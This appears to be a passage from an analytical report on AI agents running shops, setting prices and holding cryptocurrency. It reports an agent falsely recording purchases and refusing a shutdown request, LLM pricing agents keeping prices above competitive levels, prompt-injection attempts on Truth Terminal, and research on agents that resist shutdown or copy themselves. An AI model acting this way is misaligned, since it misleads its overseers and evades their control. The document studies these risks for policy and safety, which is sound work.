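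*Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools, including a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic did not let Claudius pay for anything, so that a person would see each purchase first. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them.

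Anthropic also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and control discounts, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses are a problem for any plan to have one agent supervise another. Both agents were ready to agree a price for onions to be bought the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

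The shop remained easy to exploit. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic's employees had by then tired of trying to trick Claudius, which may explain some of the improvement in its profits.

### Larger shops with human staff

Andon Labs went on to more ambitious businesses. The company wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. By June 2026 its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, was much more positive about the vending machine at Anthropic, saying "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he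 also admitted that cafés and shops are harder because they involve staff, contractors and city regulators.

An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, was put in charge of a café in Stockholm with a starting budget of about $21,000. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in roughly its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Much of that spending may have been the cost of opening, so the early loss does not show that the café could never be profitable. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that the café had no use for. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by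 Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants serve customers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna repeatedly warned a worker and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Several headlines in August 2026 said that Luna had fired the worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had also forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and someone had to remind it.

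The case is poor evidence that an AI can fire people by itself, because Andon Labs set the goal, approved the dismissal and could have stopped it. Andon Labs is also the worker's legal employer, so it is responsible for the decision. Luna still influenced the outcome, because it proposed the dismissal and kept the record the reviewers relied on.

Agents have done no better when starting businesses of their own. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a live contest in which models think up online businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. In one set of results, 15 businesses had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503.

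In a test, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg reports that it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it was harder to fool than Claudius had been. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of orders and recorded some items as bought when it had not bought them. It also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and return control to a person. Refusing a customer may have been right, but it means that an operator needs a way to stop an agent without asking it.

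### Who gains when agents bargain

Agents can make searching much faster. Someone who wants a particular dish, live music and free parking might have to phone several restaurants, while an agent can ask fifty of them within a minute. The customer can get a better evening, and a restaurant can get an order it would have missed. In Project Deal, 46 percent of the participants who answered the question said they would pay for such an agent.

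Gains from bargaining often come from the other party. The extra $27 that the Opus agent got for the bike came from the buyer. If everyone had an equally good agent, people who hate haggling or don't speak the seller's language would no longer lose out. But if the best agents are expensive, richer people will get better prices at the expense of poorer people, who may never find out.

Agents can send enquiries so easily that they also create congestion, as in the earlier example of assistants that reserve every table in town. If 100 shopping agents each wrote to 100 businesses and placed one order, sellers would have to answer 10,000 enquiries to receive 100 orders. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also expect "high-frequency negotiation". An agent that bargains faster and for more rounds may get a better deal, so everyone has a reason to pay for more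 bargaining, even if no one ends up better off relative to the others.

### Keeping agent markets separate

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose designing agent markets deliberately and partly separating them from the rest of the economy. They call a group of linked markets where agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the outside economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to develop by accident unless somebody intervenes, with agents buying and selling in the markets people already use.

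The main argument for separation is that it could contain a crash. If trading agents caused something like the flash crash of May 2010 in a highly permeable market, the losses would fall on people's savings and businesses. A completely sealed market would be useless, though, because its agents could not buy anything a person wanted. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest partial barriers, such as a special currency for agents, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. Automated monitors would freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to human experts. In risky industries, agents might first have to prove themselves in a sealed market.

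No single company can create this separation, because permeability depends on what everyone does. A shop that accepted only agent currency would probably lose customers to one that took cards. The payment industry is also moving in the opposite direction with AP2, which is meant to connect agents to existing shops and payment networks.

Separating the market would not make it fair, either. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) studied 24 small closed worlds, each with six agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, used three a day to stay in the world and dropped out at zero. Agents could earn energy by solving one of three cybersecurity tasks available each day. They could also send messages, vote and give energy to one another, but the researchers did not tell them what economic strategy to follow.

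In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers, some of them loans and others gifts that kept a struggling agent going. In a comparison world without any tasks, they talked and held elections but transferred nothing. This suggests that agents need something scarce and valuable before they trade, but there was only one comparison world, and two of the 12 main worlds had no transfers either. The agents also had tools and examples to build on, since the researchers had supplied the means to vote and transfer energy, and the models had learned from human writing about loans and elections.

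Letting an elected leader assign work increased inequality among the agents. In half of the main worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the tasks. In the other half, the elected leader had no such power, and the system assigned tasks at random. Leaders who could assign tasks often gave them to themselves, and in three cases agents traded votes for access to work. Inequality, on a scale from 0 to about 1, was 0.085 higher in the worlds where leaders assigned tasks. But in those worlds, tasks went unassigned on fewer days, and agents' longest periods without work were shorter.

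Tomašev and colleagues hope to limit inequality by giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered such an auction fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. They concede that more capable agents may still bid better, and experiments support this concern. Zhang and Shang's agents all began with the same energy, and everyone in Project Deal had the same $100, yet the people with Opus agents got better prices. Charging every customer the same posted price would protect people with weak agents more directly, but it would also prevent them from negotiating a price that suited both sides.

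## Pricing agents that keep prices high without agreeing to

A posted price protects customers only if sellers compete on price. Sellers who agree to keep prices high break the law in most countries, and investigators can look for the emails or meetings in which they agreed. Pricing programs can also hold prices above the competitive level without any contact or agreement between people, which economists call algorithmic collusion.

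### Why a seller might not cut its price

At the competitive price, no seller could earn more today by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. The joint-monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to maximize their combined profit. All the sellers would be better off at this price, but each could gain for a while by undercutting the others.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard model of demand that several later experiments have copied. The share of customers who buy from seller *i* is

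*qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ))*

where *pᵢ* is the seller's price, *a* is the quality of the products and *a₀* is the appeal of buying nothing. The sum covers all the sellers. The smaller *μ* is, the more readily customers switch to a cheaper product. A seller's profit is its share of customers multiplied by the difference between its price and its cost.

In the main version there are two sellers, each with a cost of 1, and *a* = 2, *a₀* = 0 and *μ* = 0.25. The competitive price is then about 1.47, and each seller earns 0.223. At the joint-monopoly price, about 1.92, each earns 0.337. An index of profit gain compares other outcomes with these two:

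*Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)*

Here *π* is the average profit per seller, *πᴺ* is the competitive profit and *πᴹ* is the joint-monopoly profit, so Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, each sells to about 43 percent of customers and earns about 0.304. Δ is then about 0.71, meaning the sellers get about 71 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn.

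Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.65. That period, it earns about 0.410, which is 0.073 more than before, while its rival's profit falls to about 0.197. If the rival then retaliates and both charge the competitive price for one period, the seller that cut its price earns 0.114 less that period than it would have at the old price, so it loses more than it gained from the cut. The threat of retaliation works only if sellers can see each other's prices, care about future profits and expect a response.

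### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues let pairs of programs set prices in this market using Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. Each program kept a table with an estimated long-run value for every combination of both programs' last prices and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one entry using the profit it had just made and the best value it could expect from there. It usually chose the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes picked one at random, less often over time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

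The pricing programs settled on prices that gave a Δ of 0.70 to 0.90. High prices alone might mean that the programs had failed to learn, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Programs that had no memory, or gave no weight to future profits, priced much closer to the competitive level. This is strong evidence that punishment was keeping prices up.

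But the programs learned far too slowly for most shops. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted a few minutes. When trained programs faced new rivals, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before recovering. Language models can start pricing straight away because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about markets.

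### Language models as price setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents running on GPT-4 into the same two-seller market for 300 periods at a time. In each period, an agent received its cost, a price above which nobody would buy, the notes it had written to itself in the previous period, and up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits. It then wrote down its thoughts, updated its notes and chose a price. The researchers did not give the agents the demand formula or tell them that the competitor was a program, and the agents could not send each other messages.

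Every agent's top priority was to maximise the user's profit in the long run. One version of the instructions added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. Another encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that undercutting the competitor usually sells more units. Neither version mentioned cooperation or retaliation.

Agents with either wording charged more than the competitive price. Those with the profitability wording earned close to joint-monopoly profits, and some charged more than a monopolist would. Those with the reminder about lower prices charged 1.69 on average, and their profits correspond to a Δ of about 0.55. The reminder added no new information, since agents with the other wording answered yes all 20 times when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more.

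The effect of a change in wording is also hard to predict. In a later test, the researchers told agents that profit now is always better than profit later. In theory, this should make undercutting more tempting and lower the price, and a regulator who read the instructions in advance would probably have predicted that. But the average price was 1.685, practically the same as before, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

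### Did the agents fear price wars?

The agents' notes in the main experiment contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues compared the meaning of these sentences with examples and found that 221 were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices. To test this, the researchers returned to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence warning against price wars, and let it choose a price again. This raised prices by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

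The researchers also erased the agent's other notes in both tests, but this cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that what agents write about price wars affects the prices they set. The effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, though the notes from a whole run may have more influence than one implanted sentence.

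There is less evidence that the agents punished price cuts. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's price in the next period was only about 0.01 lower with the profitability wording and about 0.002 lower with the other wording. The Q-learning programs had responded to a cut by lowering their own prices by more than a tenth. GPT-4 agents may have kept prices high mainly because they expected retaliation, even though their rivals would have retaliated very little.

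### Results with newer models

GPT-4 is long out of date, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the profitability wording. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit gave a Δ of about 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 would have earned considerably more, so prices must have varied a lot between sellers or between runs. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 too, but the result shows that two years of progress did not eliminate the problem.

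*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports the largest recent test of different models side by side. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from four developers with as little reasoning as possible. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows averages over 20 runs for eight of the eleven combinations.

| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Δ |
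|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

A low Δ does not always mean that customers got a good deal. Prices can be so high that both customers and sellers would have been better off with a cartel. The four GPT sellers, for example, made little profit because their prices had drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit.

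"Collusion" may not be the right word for Lee's results. Calvano and colleagues reserve it for high prices that sellers maintain through rewards and punishments. In Lee's markets, Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped moving. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. Prices seem to have stayed high largely through inertia. Customers pay the same either way, but inertia would be easier to break than collusion, because a rival could undercut these sellers without much risk of a price war.

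### Would high prices last in a real market?

Collusion should be harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows. With Q-learning, Δ fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents on a mid-sized open model from DeepSeek. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But four Claude sellers in Lee's experiment kept most of the monopoly gain, so the number of sellers that keeps prices near the competitive level with one model may be too few with another.

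Competing shops may also use models from different developers. Lee found that whether this disrupts coordination depends on the mixture. Adding Gemini tended to raise prices, because it started high and stopped cutting early. When the market had one of each of the four models, half of the 20 runs ended near the competitive level, but three still ended near monopoly profits. Given the number of comparisons, most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance, although the result for the four-model market is somewhat firmer. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, it found that pairs using models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

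Other differences between sellers lowered prices more. When Keppo and colleagues paired an agent that valued future profits with one that valued only current profits, prices fell from 22 to 10 percent above the competitive level. Prices fell to 7 percent above that level when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented stable high prices. However, a larger and a smaller version of the same model still kept prices 21 percent above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

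Differences between sellers may offer less protection against high prices as models improve. In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 percent above the competitive level. Prices were still 36 percent above it when one agent was impatient and 42 percent above it when one had less data. With only five runs per condition, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is a reason not to rely on these differences.

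High prices should also attract new competitors. When Calvano and colleagues let a seller enter and leave at random, Δ fell below 0.60, their largest drop from a change in market conditions. This only partly answers the objection, because their entrant was another learning program that came and went regardless of profit. A real entrant comes because prices are high and may undercut everyone to win customers. If entry is cheap, it is probably still one of the better protections against high prices.

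Shopping agents might also help by comparing prices more patiently than people do, which in the model would make customers readier to switch. But Δ stayed above 0.77 even when the Q-learning programs sold identical products, because a price war then hurts sellers more. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. Some agents tend to accept the first offer they receive, which is an obvious bias to exploit.

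The most general objection is that a simulated market is much simpler than a real one, because demand follows a fixed formula and sellers decide only the price. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, Δ fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with moderate variation and to 0.70 with more. Agents running on GPT-4 also kept prices high when demand varied. But a real seller often cannot tell whether a rival is undercutting it or has lower costs, and none of these experiments properly tests that situation. Better evidence has to come from sellers that already use pricing software.

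### German petrol stations

The rise in margins at German petrol stations, mentioned earlier, is the best-known example. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compared stations before and after they began using pricing software. They had no public list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

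A simple comparison could mislead, since a station might buy software because its local market was already changing. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions around a single station.

An early version of the study, listed under Assad, found that margins rose by an average of 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. The clearest result comes from places with exactly two stations, where margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 percent when both did. A margin is the difference between the selling price and the wholesale cost, so a station earning 10 cents a litre would earn 12.8 cents, and the pump price would rise by a much smaller percentage.

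This is the best field evidence that pricing programs can weaken competition, and it fits the experiments well. But it is indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not inspect it. People at the oil companies and stations had also chosen to install it. The study therefore provides little evidence of how language models price in practice. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun using generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced enough public data for a similar study.

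### What competition law can reach

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements. If two shopkeepers watch each other's prices and decide separately not to cut their own, they usually break no law, even if customers pay more. Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this tolerance. People find it very hard to coordinate without talking, and courts find it hard to devise a remedy. A judge can hardly order companies to ignore each other's prices.

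Fish and colleagues describe merchants who ask a chatbot to set their prices and have no wish to collude. A cautious merchant might first ask the chatbot whether it would collude, and when ChatGPT was asked this in October 2024, it said it would not. Each merchant would have given the chatbot the ordinary goal of making a profit, and no person would have approved the individual prices. Any merchant could override the chatbot, but one who sees healthy profits has little reason to look for a problem. If prices then rose, investigators would find no agreement and might find nobody who had intended the increase.

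Antitrust enforcers have more grounds for a case when sellers share a supplier of pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses possible collusion among the "spokes", the companies that adopt one supplier's software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data that it used to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old.

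Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. The support is limited because they hid a rival's past prices from one agent, and anyone can see such prices in most shops. Preventing companies from pooling private records would not stop agents from watching public prices.

Using the same pricing software as a competitor is also not illegal in itself. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software from Cendyn. By then, the plaintiffs had dropped their argument that the hotels had agreed with one another.

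Some states have passed their own laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and pressuring another business into adopting the algorithm's prices. It also reduces what plaintiffs must allege for a case to go ahead. New York has banned software that collects information from several landlords and recommends rents to them. These laws make it riskier to coordinate through a common supplier, but they probably still don't cover two shops that separately tell a general-purpose model to maximise profit and give it only public prices.

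Collusion may be easier to prosecute when agents can talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment in which agents had ways to communicate and used them to collude. Messages between real sellers' agents could give investigators evidence, but a court would still have to decide whether a deal between two agents counts as an agreement between the companies that run them.

One remedy is to tell agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did so with GPT-5-mini, prices fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. Few businesses would volunteer for such a drop, and regulators might not be able to check which instructions a company uses. The instruction also may not work everywhere. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI*, a prohibition in the prompt failed to reduce collusion, while enforcement from outside the agents did reduce it.

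Regulators could also test the agents themselves, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, by obtaining a company's pricing program and running it in a simulation of its industry. They could not do this with a human manager. But an agent's behaviour depends on its rivals. In Lee's experiment, Claude sellers had a Δ of 0.95 alongside Gemini and 0.16 in the market with one model of each kind. A useful test would therefore have to include the competitors' agents and instructions, and regulators would have to repeat it whenever a competitor changed models.

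Prosecutors have warned companies against blaming their software. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report. A company that takes this warning seriously will try to understand how its agent sets prices, but if the agent's high prices are lawful, they remain lawful after the company understands them.

Even if the law did cover such prices, it would be hard to decide whom to penalise. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept prices up and charged 1.85 on average. The DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79, won more customers and earned more, with a Δ of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. A rule against leading prices up would penalise Gemini, which gained less, while a rule based on profit would penalise DeepSeek, which charged less.

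## Agents that hold their own money

Every pricing agent has a company behind it that keeps the profit, and a regulator can at least find that company. A cryptocurrency wallet, however, lets an agent receive, store and spend money that is in nobody's name.

### How a wallet works without a bank

Banks open accounts only for people and organisations whose identity they have checked, but a program can set up a cryptocurrency wallet without any identity check. The wallet depends on a private key, a long secret number that the program can generate instantly. The key determines an address to which anyone can send coins. To spend them, the program uses the key to sign a message stating the amount and the recipient. The computers that jointly maintain the blockchain, a shared record of all payments, verify the signature and add the payment to the record without checking whether a person or a program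 holds the key.

Agents may also use very small payments more than people do. Paying a few cents for a web page never caught on because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth it, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research network based mainly at universities. An agent can decide at once by following a spending policy its operator has already set. A protocol called x402 lets programs make such payments over ordinary web traffic, mostly in stablecoins, coins tied to the dollar's value.

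When an agent shops with a customer's bank card, the bank knows who the customer is and can block the card. A blockchain payment is final, and the wallet may have no name attached to it. If the agent alone holds the key and its operator has disappeared, nobody can refund a victim. Switching the agent off would prevent further harm but leave the money in the wallet, because no one else could sign a transfer. Wu writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026) that the regulators who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not expect software to make transactions with no person involved.

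A wallet automates an agent's payments, so no person has to approve each one, but whoever runs the server can still switch the agent off. Companies that build wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, which Allen and colleagues list among the field's misconceptions. Software can also automate payments through ordinary financial systems, without a blockchain.

### Truth Terminal

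The most famous agent with money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist and web designer Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024. It ran on Llama, a model anyone can download. Ayrey had trained it further on his conversations with a version of Claude that he had prompted to drop its usual restraint. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, describes posts that were full of sexual jokes and returned often to "memetic fitness", an idea's ability to spread. The idea the bot promoted most was the Goatse Gospel, a mock religion named after an obscene internet image.

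The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin. According to *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the gift prompted the bot's ambition to have its own token, and an anonymous developer eventually created one called GOAT. It was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. A user on X asked the bot for an address where people could send it GOAT, and the bot replied with one. Other bots, built to find popular jokes and promote coins based on them, helped publicize GOAT.

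In October 2024 GOAT reached $0.52, which made the bot's 1.93 million tokens worth about $1 million. The price then plunged because someone took a spelling mistake in a post as proof that a person was writing. It recovered to a peak of $0.85, which made all the GOAT in existence worth almost $900 million. Buyers evidently paid these prices partly because they believed a machine had done this by itself. A viral post quoted by the Daily Dot described Andreessen's gift as money to help the agent "escape into the wild".

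Ayrey controlled much more than that post suggested. Lazar reports that he filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the bot would answer. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, Ayrey told Agnew "I select branches on this", meaning that he picked among the model's possible continuations and developed the ones he found interesting. Only Ayrey had access to the wallet. Many people used prompt injection to try to trick the bot into sending them money, but the bot could not move any.

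Ayrey shaped the bot's aims, selected its words, held its money and could have stopped it at any time. He also owned 1.25 million GOAT tokens, worth more than $800,000 when Lazar wrote. The bot's writing moved a market, but people made the gift, created the coin and bid up its price.

After GOAT's success, hopeful promoters sent the bot their own tokens. Cryptorank put its holdings at about $43 million in more than 500 memecoins, most of which it could not sell without ruining their price. Ayrey set up a foundation that could hire staff and buy computer chips. Pandey's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* reports that he wanted the bot to become a "sovereign, independent entity" in 2025. But people run a foundation, and Ayrey himself sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*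 reports that he sold them privately, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

The fortune has probably shrunk a great deal. Roberts (2026) reports that well-known memecoins fell by more than 90 percent in 2025, with Dogwifhat down 91 percent and Donald Trump's token down 93 percent. Truth Terminal does not seem to have become independent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) still described it as only a partial form of the kind of agent Ayrey had hoped for.

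### What would make an agent self-sovereign

Qu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, with no continuing human involvement. It must have four properties:

- It can do its work without people supervising it in real time.
- It can earn and spend enough to cover its costs without a fixed human sponsor.
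- It can continue on other computers if it loses one, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- It can change its methods when conditions change.

Under their definition, an agent is independent if it handles its own upkeep, even if it does not choose its own purpose. They assume that a developer has given the agent its main goal, such as making money, and that the agent does not rewrite that goal. A self-sovereign agent could therefore still be carrying out the wishes of someone who stopped monitoring it years ago.

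The second property has a simple test, which is that over a given period

*expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Below that level, an agent spends its savings. With a balance of *B*, daily costs of *C* and daily income of *R*, it lasts *B / (C − R)* days. An agent with $500, costs of $12 a day and income of $7 a day would last 100 days. With no income it would last about 42 days, and with income of $11 a day it would last 500. Once income reaches $12 a day, the balance stops falling. Costs of this size are realistic. Qu and colleagues cite one model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, so $12 would pay for half a day.

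If an agent's gains and losses vary randomly from day to day and average out to zero, a bad enough run will eventually use up any reserve. Even an agent that gains $1 a day on average, with typical daily swings of $20, has roughly an 8 percent chance of someday running out of money if it starts with $500, and about a 61 percent chance if it starts with $100.

### Why earning a living is hard

Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility but acknowledge that no complete one exists yet. They identify four gaps. Agents struggle with paid work that involves long exchanges with a client and repeated revisions. Few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it spends, even though an agent can finish a job and still lose money on it. Small errors accumulate over long tasks because an agent builds on its own earlier output. When an agent changes its own instructions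 or code, it may lose abilities it had before.

Their main evidence for the first gap is a 2025 test in which the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved so much since then that this figure is mostly of historical interest. The second gap is more persistent. Andon Labs' contest for online businesses, described earlier, does measure both income and costs, and every business in the published results lost money.

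Qu and colleagues point out that an agent need not be good at everything. It could support itself with one narrow kind of work, or work only when prices are favourable, and falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable. These are good reasons to think a self-funding agent is possible. However, if a job is easy for one agent, thousands of others can offer to do it too, and competition will push the price towards the cost of running a model. An agent would need some advantage over its competitors to keep earning a surplus for long.

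The need for income could also affect how an agent behaves. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to maximise its revenue might find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer did not intend this. They expect safety training to make this less likely but not impossible.

Developers have a reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies of an agent share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect these to appear before agents that keep their whole surplus. In that case the early self-funding agents would have an owner collecting money from them, and investigators could try to trace the payments. An agent with no beneficiary is more likely to come from someone running an experiment or making a point.

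### The IC3 review and "unstoppable" agents

When the University of Bern (2026) announced the IC3 review in June, Ari Juels, one of the review's editors, commented that combining crypto and AI naively "can be like soldering Jell-O". Most of the review covers other topics, such as detecting fraud and proving which program a computer has run. In a short section, Allen and colleagues discuss unstoppable autonomous agents, which they define as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down". These agents may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release one deliberately, perhaps to do harm, or an agent built for an ordinary service might escape its restrictions and copy itself.

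Allen and colleagues give several reasons to take the possibility seriously. They cite METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Another study found that models could already make a working copy of themselves on the same machine. They also refer to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek money and try to keep running, because both help with almost any goal.

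As evidence against this, they cite tests in which models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers but not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. The tests date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better, so the results are weak evidence about what agents can do in late 2026. The section gives no example of an unstoppable agent in operation.

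The review leaves open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such an agent on a network that no single party controls. Allen and colleagues consider reputation scores inadequate because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it does damage. They suggest limits on how much and how often an agent can spend, and automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend its permissions when its spending looks abnormal. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (Marino, 2025) also proposes testing agents' ability to use blockchains before release and building kill switches into smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). These measures would work best on agents whose developers cooperate, since someone who wanted to release an unstoppable agent would leave them out.

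### Who can still cut an agent off

The word "unstoppable" describes blockchain payments better than the agents that make them. An agent needs a model, a computer and usually a way to reach customers, which different companies provide. A developer such as OpenAI can close the account through which an agent uses its model, and a hosting company can shut down the agent's server. Qu and colleagues accept that either step would stop an agent that can cover its own costs but depends on one host, however much money it had.

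The money is also easier to block than the word "decentralised" suggests. Most automated payments use stablecoins, and Allen and colleagues note that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze coins and do so when sanctions require it. Financial regulation mostly applies at the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and these exchanges can refuse a suspicious customer.

Qu and colleagues reply that such controls will make self-sovereign agents rarer but won't prevent them. That seems right, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and some hosts are less careful than others. Companies also have to notice an agent before they can act, and OpenAI apparently took weeks to notice its own agents on the German wiki. An agent that paid its bills and bothered nobody might give its host no reason to look. Qu and colleagues add that rare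 things can matter, as early computer viruses did.

### Agents that ask for $20

In late summer 2026, the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents asking for money. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that the emails came from iLands, which calls itself a "user-generated agent network". Many of the agents offered to write articles for a fee. An agent named Yun, whose profile picture seemed to show a child, said that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. It said that every action used up part of its budget, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me".

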